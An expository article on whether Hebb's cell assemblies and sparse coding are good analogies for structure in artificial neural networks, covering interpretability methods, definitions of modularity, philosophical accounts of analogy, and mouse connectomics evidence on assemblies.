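# Cell assemblies and sparse coding as analogies for structure in artificial neural networks

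## What is being compared, and how an analogy can support a claim

Artificial neural networks are computer programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which are set by a training procedure. They take their name and part of their original design from the brain. Researchers who try to work out what happens inside them also draw on two ideas from neuroscience. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that learning ties neurons into groups, which he called cell assemblies, and that each group acts as a whole. Sparse coding is the later proposal that the visual system represents each image with a few active elements out of a large set. Both ideas bear on the practical problem of how to divide a network into parts when its individual elements often make little sense on their own. Whether an answer from the brain applies to artificial networks depends on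 how alike the two are, and in which respects.

### Neurons and units

A biological neuron receives electrical input from other cells through contacts called synapses. When enough input adds up within a short time, the cell fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels along its output fibre to other cells. Spikes are much alike, but their frequency and timing vary. Most neurons either excite all the cells they contact or inhibit all of them. The cortex is also heavily recurrent, meaning that a cell's activity returns to it through other cells, which lets a group of neurons sustain its own activity for a while.

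The artificial counterpart is often called a neuron too, but the word "unit" keeps the two apart. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

Here *b* is a constant, and a common choice of *f* returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The unit outputs one number per pass through the network, and that number carries no timing information. Weights can be positive or negative, so the same unit can raise the output of one target and lower that of another. Some artificial networks have recurrent connections, but in most of the large ones now in use, signals run only forward during a pass.

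Gradient descent sets the weights. The training program measures the network's error on a batch of examples as a single number *L*, calculates how *L* would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error: $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where *η* sets the size of the step. Even a weight deep inside the network therefore changes in response to error at the output, whereas in Hebb's proposal a connection changes in response to the recent activity of the two cells it joins. Rules this different may not produce the same kinds of group.

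### Layers, transformers and features

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units, and each layer works on the output of the layer before. For any one input, the outputs of a layer's units form a list of numbers called the activation vector. A layer of 1,000 units produces 1,000 numbers, which also define a point in a 1,000-dimensional space.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. That vector starts a running total for the token's position, called the residual stream, which every later layer reads from and adds to. Attention layers alternate with MLP ("multilayer perceptron") layers. Attention layers contain components called attention heads, each of which calculates which earlier tokens matter for the current one and copies information from them. MLP layers work on each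 position separately and contain units of the kind described above, which are usually what people mean by the units of a language model. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Within a single pass, no unit's output returns to that unit, and the model's output feeds back into it only through the tokens added to the text.

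Interpretability is the attempt to explain what such a model does, using its input and internal structure, in terms a person can follow. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who argue that the field should borrow from neuroscience, also hope that such explanations would help to predict a model's behaviour and fix faults such as false or toxic output. Researchers mostly look for features, which are properties of the input that they claim the network represents, usually as directions in the space of activation vectors. Their examples include the edge detectors of vision models and the concept "Golden Gate Bridge". A feature need not correspond to a single unit. One reason, according to the superposition hypothesis, is that a network may represent more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions.

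Researchers usually check for a feature by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the property off the activation vector. A successful probe shows that the information is available, but not that the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) supports this point with evidence from both brains and language models. Experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it. Language models can likewise encode linguistic properties that their training task never required.

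Ablation tests more directly whether a model uses a particular part. The researcher sets a unit's output to zero, or removes some larger part, and records what changes in the model's behaviour. If the model can no longer do something, the part mattered, but the result doesn't show what it contributed. Hu and colleagues use zebra finches to warn that a large effect can overstate what a part does. Suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, yet birds with a permanent lesion in the same place recover, because the sudden loss also upsets circuits further along. A small effect can also understate what a part does, since later components in a language model can partly make up for an ablated attention head, by an amount that varies with the input.

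### Three meanings of "module"

Calling a group of neurons a cell assembly means claiming that they belong together. Neuroscientists and AI researchers often call such groups modules, but "module" has at least three meanings, and people can easily take evidence for a module in one sense as evidence for a module in another.

A module can be defined by wiring, by joint use or by representation. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) uses the wiring definition, in which a module is a set of elements with dense connections among themselves and sparse connections to the rest. One finds such modules by inspecting the weights. Under the joint-use definition, a module is a set of parts that the network uses together for some inputs and leaves idle together for others. One finds these by recording activity over many inputs. Under the representation definition,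 modules are separable features. For example, one can change the colour that an activation vector encodes without changing the encoded shape. One finds these by comparing activation vectors.

A small invented network, built in three different ways, shows how much these can differ. It has four units, and its inputs describe playing pieces, each red or blue and round or square. The input *c* is 1 for red and 0 for blue, and *s* is 1 for round and 0 for square.

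- **Paired wiring.** Units 1 and 3 each compute 1 + *c* + *s*. Unit 1 sends its result to unit 2 and unit 3 sends its result to unit 4, and the receivers copy it. No connection joins the two pairs.
- **Mixed weights.** Every unit reads both inputs and connects to no other unit. Units 1 and 3 compute 2 + *c* + *s*, and units 2 and 4 compute 2 + *c* − *s*.
- **Switching groups.** The connections are the same as with mixed weights, but units 1 and 2 compute *c* + *s* − 1 and units 3 and 4 compute 2 − *c* − *s*, with zero in place of any negative result.

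The activation vectors are then as follows.

| Piece | Paired wiring | Mixed weights | Switching groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, round | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4, 2, 4, 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| red, square | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| blue, round | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3, 1, 3, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| blue, square | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 2, 2 |

Paired wiring gives two perfect modules in the sense of connections but none in the other senses. All four units are active for every piece, and a red square gives the same vector as a blue circle, so colour and shape can't be read off separately. With mixed weights, the wiring is even and every unit is again always active, but the features are separable because the sum of units 1 and 2 depends only on colour and their difference only on shape. Switching groups give modules in the sense of joint use, since units 1 and 2 are used together for red circles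 and units 3 and 4 for everything else. The wiring is as even as with mixed weights, but colour and shape are inseparable.

One can build anything on paper, but trained networks show a similar gap. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, joined two recurrent sub-networks of 100 units each and varied the share *p* of possible connections between them. Each half received its own handwritten digit. The whole had to return one digit or the other, depending on whether both were odd or even alike, so the halves needed to exchange only a single bit. To score the wiring they used Q, a standard measure that compares the connections inside groups with what chance would give. For two equal halves it works out as

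$$Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

and runs from 0 (everything connected) to 0.5 (no connections between the halves).

They then tested whether each half had specialised in its own digit. Specialisation here means roughly how far a sub-network can do a sub-task on its own, following the definition in the survey *Modularity in Deep Learning* (2023). Béna and Goodman measured it in three ways: retraining a narrow output stage, finding which weights matter for a digit, and testing whether a half's activity stays similar when only the other half's digit changes. On the retraining and activity measures, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, where fewer than one in a hundred of the possible cross-connections exist. On the weight-based measure, it rose earlier, but not by much until about Q = 0.4. A network at Q = 0.35, with about 18 per cent of the possible cross-connections,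 could show little or no specialisation, although its wiring diagram would look strongly modular.

This is one small network on one hand-made task, so it cannot set a threshold for brains or language models, but it does show that inferring function from wiring can fail. In the cat's cortex, however, modules defined by wiring correspond to large functional units such as those for vision and hearing, according to *Perspective* (2014), a review of brain networks. Anatomists have mapped all the neurons and connections of the roundworm *C. elegans*, but He and colleagues note that the map alone was not enough to explain how the worm behaves.

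### Hesse's account of analogy

In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse gave the standard account of how a likeness between two systems can support a further claim. She distinguishes the positive analogy, which consists of the properties the systems share, from the negative analogy, which consists of their known differences, and the neutral analogy, which consists of properties that one system has and the other may or may not have. Someone who argues from analogy infers that the second system also has one of these neutral properties.

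Suppose a cook knows that her bread dough doubles in size in a warm kitchen and wonders whether her pizza dough will too. Both doughs contain flour, water and yeast, which are the positive part of the analogy. Only the pizza dough contains oil, which is the negative part. Whether the pizza dough will double is the neutral part. The argument that it will double is good because both doughs contain yeast, which produces the gas that makes dough rise. Shortcrust pastry also resembles bread dough in many ways, including its flour, water, colour and feel, but none of these similarities gives any reason to expect it to rise.

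Hesse's central requirement is that the shared properties be causally connected to the property one wants to infer. *Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) lists her other two requirements, which are that the similarities include observable ones and that the known differences not involve any essential feature of the first system. If the cook had killed the pizza yeast with boiling water, the argument would fail no matter how many other similarities there were.

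The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) finds the causal demand too strict. It cites Benjamin Franklin, who in 1749 listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory and asked whether pointed metal would attract lightning too. Franklin knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to pointed metal, but his argument was still reasonable. John Norton makes the opposite objection in *The Material Theory of Induction*, that a causal link is not enough, and describes analogies that met a demand of this kind and failed. Heat flows from hot to cold much as a fluid would, and a fluid's flow is connected to its being a substance, so physicists concluded that heat is a substance that nothing can create or destroy. By the middle of the nineteenth century, experiments had shown that heat and work convert into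 each other. Norton argues that no general rule separates good analogies from bad, so he proposes looking for the particular fact about the second system that would justify the inference.

Hesse's demand is still a good filter for claims based on analogy. A claim is worth testing if someone can explain how the shared properties would bring about the inferred one. Without that explanation, even a long list of similarities gives the claim little support.

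### Three uses of an idea from neuroscience

How much resemblance an analogy needs depends on its purpose. An analogy used to generate hypotheses needs very little. Some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms like tuning forks and searched atomic spectra for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body. Quantum theory later explained the spectral lines quite differently, but the analogy had given the physicists something definite to look for. Similarly, researchers can use Hebb's idea of cell assemblies to look for groups of units that act together, regardless of how closely a unit resembles a neuron.

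Researchers also borrow methods from neuroscience, and already do so heavily. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the linear probe is essentially the same technique as multi-voxel pattern analysis, which brain researchers use to decode brain activity. Representational similarity analysis, which compares systems by which inputs they treat as similar, was also first used on recordings of brain activity and later applied to artificial networks. Researchers can use a borrowed method without believing that models work like brains, as long as it gives correct answers about the network they are studying. They can check this by testing the method on a network whose workings are known.

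Using an analogy as evidence needs the most support of the three uses. Someone might argue that a model contains a certain structure because brains contain it, or that a method's output must be the model's real parts because the visual cortex uses a similar code. The arguer has to know that the brain has the structure, know what produces it there, and show that the same cause operates in the model and that nothing blocks it. Philosophers disagree about how strongly even a good analogy then supports the claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, Hesse later argued that an analogy from shared observable properties can raise the probability of a claim, whereas Bartha holds that it can only make the claim plausible enough to investigate, because the similarities were already known. On Bartha's view, the evidence has to come from the model itself.

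Claims about the brain that are based on a model must meet the same standard. Hu and colleagues treat a mechanism found in a network as a hypothesis about the outside world, because the network may reach the same results by a different computation. They ask for behavioural experiments, new data or direct measurements before anyone accepts the hypothesis.

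## Hebb's cell assembly and the evidence for it in brains

It is hard to establish whether brains contain cell assemblies, because Hebb's theory makes several claims and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### The theory of 1949

In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), Hebb tried to explain how a perception or an idea could outlast the stimulus that set it off, using only what physiologists knew about nerve cells. A reflex path can't explain this, because a signal that runs straight from a sense organ to a muscle is soon gone. Hebb found his answer in the work of the anatomist Rafael Lorente de Nó, who had described the closed circuits that make the cortex recurrent. Brown (2026), in *The influence of Cajal and Lorente de Nó*, calls these circuits the crucial element of Hebb's theory. Hebb's unpublished papers show that he had been thinking about changes at synapses since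 his master's thesis of 1932, but he didn't come across the closed circuits until 1944.

Activity that travels round such a circuit, or reverberates, outlasts the stimulus but soon fades, so Hebb needed a second mechanism to leave a permanent record. His learning postulate was that if the axon (output fibre) of cell A is close enough to excite cell B and "repeatedly or persistently takes part in firing it", some growth or chemical change in one or both cells makes A better at firing B. Hebb called the general idea old, and *The Hebb Synapse Before Hebb* (Brown, Bligh and Garden, 2021) describes several earlier versions.

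Hebb's postulate is narrower than the later slogan "neurons that fire together, wire together", because it requires cell A to help fire cell B, so A must fire slightly earlier. Two cells that respond to the same flash of light at the same instant don't meet this condition unless one also helps fire the other.

Together, both mechanisms allow a stimulus that recurs often enough to build a group of connected neurons. Each time, the stimulus sets many of the same neurons reverberating, which gives them repeated chances to help fire one another, and their connections strengthen. Hebb called the result a cell assembly, a diffuse set of cells in the cortex and the diencephalon (a deeper part of the brain) that is "capable of acting briefly as a closed system". One assembly can help excite another. Hebb called a series of assemblies active in turn a phase sequence, and proposed it as the basis of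 a train of thought. His main example was a person learning to see a triangle. Each corner gets its own assembly because the eyes keep returning to it. As the eyes move from corner to corner, the three assemblies come to excite one another in sequence, and eventually another assembly forms for the whole triangle.

### Six claims

For testing, the theory of the assembly divides into six claims.

1. **Co-firing.** The members of an assembly tend to fire together.
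2. **Mutual excitation.** Members excite one another more strongly than they excite other neurons.
3. **Completion.** Activating some of the members activates the rest.
4. **Persistence.** The group stays active for a while after the stimulus ends.
5. **Learning.** Repeated joint activity forms the group.
6. **Overlap.** One neuron can belong to several assemblies.

In Hebb's account, learning produces the mutual excitation, which in turn produces completion and persistence. Co-firing is the easiest claim to check but the weakest evidence for the others, since neurons also fire together when a common source drives them. For example, in the switching groups of the invented four-unit network described earlier, units 1 and 2 always turn on together although no connection joins them.

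### The learning rule and why it needs help

The simplest formula for Hebb's postulate is

$$\Delta w = \eta\,x\,y$$

where *x* is the activity of the sending cell, *y* that of the receiving cell, *w* the strength of the connection and *η* the step size, as in gradient descent. If either cell is silent, nothing changes. The formula is cruder than the postulate, because it treats the two cells alike and ignores which of them fired first.

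The rule is also unstable, because a stronger connection makes the receiving cell more active, which strengthens the connection further. Suppose the receiving cell has only this one input, so that *y* = *wx*. The change is then *ηwx²*, which is proportional to the weight. With *x* = 1 and *η* = 0.1, the weight grows by 10 per cent at every repetition, so a weight of 0.5 reaches 1.3 after ten repetitions and nearly 59 after fifty. Because firing rates are never negative, the rule cannot weaken a connection, and eventually all the neurons that are ever active together will excite one another strongly. Erkki Oja's rule of 1982, Δ*w* = *ηy*(*x* − *yw*), subtracts a term that grows with the receiver's activity. In the same example, growth then stops at *w* = 1.

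Brains also have inhibition, which Hebb's 1949 theory largely lacks. *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* (Brown, 2020) reports that Hebb had sketched a mechanism for inhibitory synapses in 1934 but later dropped it. When Nathaniel Rochester and his colleagues at IBM simulated the theory on an early computer in 1956, groups resembling assemblies appeared only after they added inhibition. *Inhibitory neurons control the consolidation of neural assemblies* describes a similar result from much more recent simulations. Networks with Hebbian synapses formed modules and kept them after training if they contained separate excitatory and inhibitory neurons. Purely excitatory networks failed, and so did networks in which a single neuron could, like an artificial unit, excite some targets and inhibit others. This is a small reason not to assume that Hebb's rule would build the same groups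 in artificial networks, although the result comes from only one type of simulated neuron.

### A model of completion and overlap

Mutual excitation lets part of a group activate the whole group, but it can also spread activity into the wrong group. A very small model shows this problem. Each unit is either on or off. A connection of weight 1 joins every two units that share a group, and there are no other connections. At each step, a unit turns on if its total input from active units reaches a threshold. An outside source keeps units 1 and 2 on as the cue.

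| Groups | Threshold | On after step 1 | On after step 2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4} and {4,5,6,7} | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | first group completes, no spread |
| {1,2,3,4} and {3,4,5,6} | 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | activity spreads to the second group |
| {1,2,3,4} and {3,4,5,6} | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | no completion |

When the groups share only unit 4, the cue gives units 3 and 4 an input of 2 each, and they turn on. Unit 5 then gets an input of only 1, from unit 4, and stays off. When the groups share units 3 and 4, units 5 and 6 each get an input of 2 once both shared units are on, so they turn on too. Raising the threshold to 3 keeps units 5 and 6 off, but the cue is then too weak to turn on units 3 and 4.

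In this model the cue gives each missing member an input equal to the number of cued units, while a completed group gives each outsider in the neighbouring group an input equal to the number of shared units. Completion without spread therefore requires

$$\text{shared units} < \text{threshold} \le \text{cued units}$$

With two shared units and a cue of two units, no threshold meets both conditions. If the cue also includes unit 3, a threshold of 3 works. So assemblies can overlap, but the more they overlap, the larger the cue needed to recall a whole assembly. The Assembly Calculus, a mathematical model of computing with assemblies, instead limits the spread of activity by allowing only a fixed number of the most strongly driven neurons to fire.

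The model also shows persistence, but too much of it. If the outside source stops activating units 1 and 2 in the first case, all four units stay on indefinitely, because each still has three active partners. A brain needs something to end the activity, such as inhibition or fatigue in the cells.

### Selective neurons, population codes and engrams

The best-known rival to the assembly as the basic unit of perception is the single neuron. In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a neuron doctrine for perceptual psychology, in which perception corresponds to activity in a small number of highly selective neurons. In his view, each of these neurons represents something about as complex as what a word names, and a higher firing rate corresponds to greater certainty that the thing is present. Barlow also held that the senses represent a scene as completely as possible with the fewest active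 neurons, an idea that leads to sparse coding.

The extreme version of this view is the "grandmother cell", a single neuron that responds to a person's grandmother, however she appears, and to nothing else. The term comes from a comic story that the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin told his students around 1969. Barlow's view was less extreme, because he expected a scene to activate several selective neurons together, each contributing part of the description.

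A neuron that responds selectively to one person could represent that person by itself or as part of an assembly. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and found a neuron that responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to other pictures. If an assembly of thousands of neurons represented her, an electrode beside any one of them could have produced the same recording. If a single cell represented a patient's grandmother, its death would remove that representation, whereas an assembly could still represent her after losing one neuron. Hebb's theory also covers the connections between neurons in much more detail than Barlow's doctrine does. In his 2018 article *Barlow versus Hebb*, Howard Eichenbaum asked when it will be time to give up feature detectors and adopt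 the assembly as the unit of cognition.

A population code also uses many neurons, but it need not involve an assembly. For example, a hundred neurons might each respond to a broad range of movement directions, with different preferred directions. A researcher can get a good estimate of the movement direction by averaging the preferred directions, weighted by how strongly each neuron fires, even if none of the neurons are connected to each other. *Out of the single‐neuron straitjacket*, a review article, distinguishes independent codes like this one from codes that depend on coordinated activity among the neurons. Only the coordinated kind resembles Hebb's proposal. Many studies that use the word "ensemble" group neurons only because they are in the same brain area.

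An engram is the physical trace of a memory. The zoologist Richard Semon coined the word at the start of the twentieth century. Neuroscientists now call a cell an engram cell if it was active during learning and holds part of the trace. Brown and colleagues regard engram theory as a restatement of Hebb's theory, and it largely is in spirit, since it relies on synaptic change and on recall of the whole trace from a part. But the definition of an engram cell doesn't require engram cells to excite one another, so an experimenter can find an engram without finding an assembly.

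### Groups that light can create and recall

The most direct experiments on completion and learning use light to make chosen neurons fire. Researchers add two proteins to neurons, one that makes a cell fire when a laser hits it and another that glows when the cell is active, so they can stimulate a few cells and watch their neighbours.

In *Imprinting and Recalling Cortical Ensembles* (2016), Luis Carrillo-Reid, Rafael Yuste and colleagues repeatedly made a set of neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice fire together. Afterwards the same neurons fired together spontaneously, and still did so on later days, while earlier groups remained intact. In some cases, stimulating a single neuron activated the rest of the new group. This is good evidence that joint activity can form a group and that activating part of a group can activate the whole.

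In 2019 Carrillo-Reid, Yuste and colleagues tested whether groups of neurons that fire together affect behavior. Mice learned to respond to one visual pattern and hold back for another, and the team identified the neurons that were active together during the task. Stimulating two well-chosen members reactivated the group and improved the mouse's performance. It could also trigger the trained response with nothing on the screen. Activating neurons with no preference for the pattern made performance worse.

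These experiments did not measure synapses. A group could have become easier to recall because connections between its members had grown, as Hebb proposed, or because each member had become easier to fire, so that existing weak connections were enough. Work from Yuste's laboratory published in 2022 supports the second explanation, at least for slices of mouse cortex, where stimulating neurons together changed the cells' excitability. The laser also makes neurons fire more synchronously than they may ever do in ordinary vision. The experiments therefore show that cortex can form recallable groups, but it is uncertain how often it does so by the mechanism Hebb proposed.

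Some assemblies seem to form without sensory experience. *Emergence of spontaneous assembly activity in developing neural networks without afferent input* reports that assemblies in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, persist without sensory input. The paper's simulations suggest that short-range excitatory connections can account for the assemblies' spatial arrangement. The existence of an assembly is therefore weaker evidence that experience formed it, though Hebbian learning could still be involved, because spontaneous activity could also strengthen synapses.

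### Whether neurons that respond alike excite one another

Testing mutual excitation requires measuring neurons' activity and mapping their connections, and until recently nobody could do both for more than a small patch of tissue. The MICrONS project recorded an estimated 75,909 excitatory neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse while it watched videos. The project then cut the same tissue, about a cubic millimetre, into thin slices and reconstructed the wiring from electron microscope images.

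In *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025) used these data to ask whether neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect. They traced the outputs of 148 neurons to 4,811 receiving neurons whose activity had also been recorded. To measure similarity, they trained an artificial network to predict each neuron's responses and compared the predictions for 250 new ten-second clips. They reached the same conclusions when they calculated similarity directly from the recordings.

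Neighbouring neurons often respond alike and also have more chances to touch, so Ding and colleagues compared connected pairs with pairs in which the sender's axon came within five thousandths of a millimetre of the receiver's dendrite (one of its input branches) but formed no synapse. Connected pairs responded more alike than these close but unconnected pairs, which in turn responded more alike than pairs whose branches never came close. The pattern held within and between visual areas, including for connections that run back from later areas to earlier ones.

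In the upper layers of the primary visual cortex, connected neurons preferred edges of similar orientation, as earlier studies had found. But this was a negative result, because the near misses had equally similar preferences, apparently due to a local bias towards some orientations in that piece of cortex. Without the near misses for comparison, the similarity would have looked like a rule about which neurons form synapses.

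Similar neurons tend to be more strongly connected, but the tendency is weak. Larger synapses are usually stronger, so under Hebb's theory similar neurons should have larger synapses between them. Across 6,608 connected pairs, the correlation between similarity and synapse size was positive but only 0.032, so similarity accounts for about a tenth of one per cent of the variation in size. The tendency is clearer in the number of synapses, as similar neurons formed more of them for each millimetre that their branches ran side by side. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* reports the same preference with other measures of similarity for 706 connected pairs, but those pairs come from the same mouse and so can't show that the rule holds in others.

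Ding and colleagues also found that, in three of the four types of connection they examined, neurons that receive input from the same neuron resembled one another more than the pairwise rule would predict. This looks more like a group than a preference between pairs. One would expect such clustering from Hebb's theory, though it could also have other causes.

They consider their findings consistent with Hebbian learning, but their simulation shows why the findings aren't strong evidence for it. They trained an artificial recurrent network of 1,000 units to classify images, using gradient descent and no Hebbian rule. After training, units that responded alike had stronger connections than before, and units with a shared input resembled one another more than the pairwise rule implied. Removing connections between similar units harmed the network's accuracy more than removing random connections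 of the same strength. So a trained artificial network can develop and use the wiring that Hebb's second claim describes, through a learning process quite different from the one in his fifth. This is encouraging for the comparison of brains with recurrent networks, but it also means that we can't tell from wiring of this kind, in a brain or a machine, which learning rule produced it.

### Excitation within assemblies and inhibition between them

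Similar responses are only indirect evidence that neurons belong to the same assembly. Wagner-Carena and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *Hebb's Vision*, tested the theory more directly by identifying assemblies first. They recorded neurons in mouse visual cortex, searched for groups whose activity was correlated in ways that comparing pairs of neurons would not reveal, and then examined the wiring of the same cells with an electron microscope. An earlier version of the preprint reports many assemblies that share neurons, which supports the claim that assemblies overlap, and some neurons that belong to none.

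The assemblies responded more reliably to repeated films than random groups of equal size, and their activity indicated more accurately what the mouse was seeing. The search selected neurons that fire together, so their firing together is not a new finding. The reliability may also follow partly from the search, since neurons that respond to a film in the same way every time will tend to correlate with one another. The more accurate decoding is more useful evidence because it suggests that the groups carry information about what the animal sees.

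Neurons in assemblies had more connections to the network as a whole than neurons outside them. Contrary to Hebb's prediction, direct excitatory connections between members of the same assembly were not markedly stronger. But the indirect inhibitory pathways, in which members of one assembly excited inhibitory neurons that suppressed the members of other assemblies, were significantly stronger.

Inhibition of this kind would solve the problem in the small model above. In the two groups that share units 3 and 4, with the threshold at 2, suppose units 1 and 2 each inhibit units 5 and 6 with weight −1. A cue of units 1 and 2 still turns on units 3 and 4. Units 5 and 6 each get +2 from the shared units and −2 from units 1 and 2, so they stay off. The first group completes without activity spreading to the second, which no threshold could achieve with excitation alone. Groups that overlap this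 heavily can stay separate if each inhibits the units that belong only to the other. The model still needs excitation within the group to complete it, so inhibition supplements Hebb's mechanism here but can't replace it.

Reimann, Egas Santander and colleagues (2024), in *Specific inhibition and disinhibition in the higher-order structure of a cortical connectome*, also found inhibition with specific targets, this time in the MICrONS tissue. In many models, by contrast, inhibition acts on all neurons alike. Excitation in the same tissue flowed mainly forward through large groups of neurons, which fits poorly with reverberation because reverberation needs paths that lead back. But the tissue was a cubic millimetre, so the researchers could not have seen a circuit that leaves it and returns.

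Wiring studies generally provide less evidence about persistence than about the other claims, and recordings provide better evidence. Since the early 1970s, experimenters have known of neurons in the monkey's prefrontal cortex that keep firing for seconds while the animal waits to use something it has just seen. Activity circulating among these neurons is a leading explanation for why they keep firing after the stimulus has gone, but such recordings alone don't establish that it is the cause.

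### The wiring of a memory

The hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories of events, allows a different test because experimenters can control what an animal learns and mark the cells active at the time. They can then reactivate the marked cells with light. In 2012, Xu Liu and colleagues showed that mice freeze as if afraid when light reactivates cells that were active during a frightening experience, even though nothing in the surroundings is a reminder of it. Silencing such cells disrupts normal recall. These results show that the cells matter to the memory, but not how they are connected.

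In *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave mice foot shocks in an unfamiliar place. The mice carried a genetic label that switches on in strongly active neurons, but only when a drug is present, and the team injected the drug half an hour after training. About 9 per cent of the main excitatory neurons in areas CA3 and CA1 were labelled, against 2.5 per cent in untrained mice given the same drug. A week later the researchers used electron microscopy to reconstruct the synapses that CA3 neurons form on CA1 neurons. Each block of tissue contained about 200,000 synapses.

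Labelled CA3 neurons did not favour labelled CA1 neurons, although they should have if learning had bound the active cells together. About 85 per cent of the labelled CA3 neurons' contacts were with unlabelled cells. Because most cells are unlabelled, that figure alone is not evidence against a preference, but the unlabelled CA3 neurons distributed their contacts in much the same way.

Synapse size tests Hebb's rule even more closely. Under Δ*w* = *ηxy*, a synapse should grow only if the sender and the receiver were both active. The table gives median volumes, in thousandths of a cubic micrometre, for the two sides of the synapse, the sender's terminal and the receiver's spine (the small bump on a dendrite where most excitatory synapses sit).

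| Sender active in training | Receiver active in training | Spine head | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 24 | 110 |
| no | yes | 24 | 130 |
| yes | no | 32 | 190 |
| yes | yes | 31 | 210 |

Spines were about a third larger where the sender had been active, and the receiver's activity made almost no difference. Terminals showed nearly the same pattern. These synapses changed with the sender's activity, *x*, and hardly at all with the product of *x* and the receiver's activity, *y*.

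Most terminals contact a single spine, but terminals that contact several were also about 1.6 times as common on the axons of labelled neurons as on those of unlabelled ones. Roughly a quarter of these terminals on labelled axons reached more than two spines, against 11 per cent on unlabelled axons. The extra contacts went to labelled and unlabelled cells without preference. None of this happened in mice that had visited the new place without receiving shocks, so it has to do with the fear and not just with activity. Learning seems to have connected the active neurons to more cells in general, whereas under Hebb's theory they would connect more with one another.

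Earlier work with light microscopes had found that CA3 and CA1 neurons active in the same learning episode do connect preferentially. Uytiepo and colleagues give differences in resolution, analysis and timing as possible reasons for the discrepancy. The earlier measurements were made sooner after learning, and an initial Hebbian phase might give way to broader rewiring within the week. They also cite evidence that only 16 per cent of the CA1 neurons recruited during fear learning become active again at recall. If a group's membership changes that much, a label applied during learning will miss many of the cells that later carry the memory.

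Another reason for caution is that the connection from CA3 to CA1 runs one way. CA1 is usually described as a feed-forward area, while CA3 has the dense connections among its own cells that a reverberating group would need. The experiment is therefore a good test of Hebb's postulate about two cells in sequence, but it does not test for a closed assembly, which might still exist inside CA3.

### How the results fit together

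Some of the disagreement comes from what each team compared. Ding and colleagues compared neurons that respond alike, Wagner-Carena and colleagues compared members of groups that fire together, and Uytiepo and colleagues compared cells active during the same episode of a few minutes. A pair of neurons can meet any one of these conditions and fail the other two. The visual results also reflect the whole life of a mouse, while the hippocampal results reflect a single bad experience a week earlier.

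The teams also measured different things. Ding and colleagues found their clearest effects in how often similar neurons connect, with hardly any difference in synapse size, while the negative result of Wagner-Carena and colleagues concerns the strength of connections, so both findings can be true. A weak preference is also easy to miss in a small sample. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10 per cent of unrelated pairs connect and 12 per cent of related ones. An assembly of 20 neurons has 380 possible connections, so one would expect about 46 actual connections, compared with 38 at the unrelated rate. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size. With 10,000 possible connections, one would expect 1,200 compared with 1,000, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

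Another possibility is that the neurons in many assemblies fire together because they share input. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, a computer simulation study, estimated how well different kinds of wiring predict whether a simulated neuron belongs to an assembly. Knowing a neuron's input from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses, removed up to 30 per cent of the uncertainty about its membership. Its connections with other cortical neurons removed up to 22 per cent, and the arrangement of synapses on its dendrites up to 10 per cent. If real cortex is similar, connections between members matter, but shared outside input matters at least as much.

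There is good evidence that neurons form overlapping groups that fire together, that at least some of these groups become fully active when only part of the group is activated, and that neurons with similar responses connect to each other somewhat more often than other neurons do. The evidence is much weaker for the central step in Hebb's explanation, that learning strengthens the excitation among a group's members and that this excitation makes them fire as a group.

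### The complaint that the concept is ill-defined

Hebb described the assembly loosely, and later definitions vary. In *Theory of Connectivity*, Li, Liu and Tsien (2016) complain that the concept "still remains ill-defined", and ask how large an assembly is, how it is organised and what it computes. They propose that a circuit receiving *i* distinct kinds of input should contain one group of neurons for every possible combination of them, which makes 2<sup>*i*</sup> − 1 groups. Four inputs would give 15 groups, from specialists that respond to one input to generalists that respond to all four. Li and colleagues think that development lays down this wiring before any learning takes place, so what they call assemblies would not fit Hebb's fifth claim.

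The complaint is fair, and the vagueness has practical consequences. A researcher who finds assemblies by searching for correlated activity has assumed the first claim and tested none of the others. One who defines them by strong mutual connections has assumed the second. If both report that cortex contains cell assemblies, they seem to agree, but they may have found different groups of cells. Defenders can also switch definitions when a test goes badly. If assemblies without unusually strong internal excitation still count, as Wagner-Carena and colleagues allow, it is hard to say what result would show that Hebb was wrong about them.

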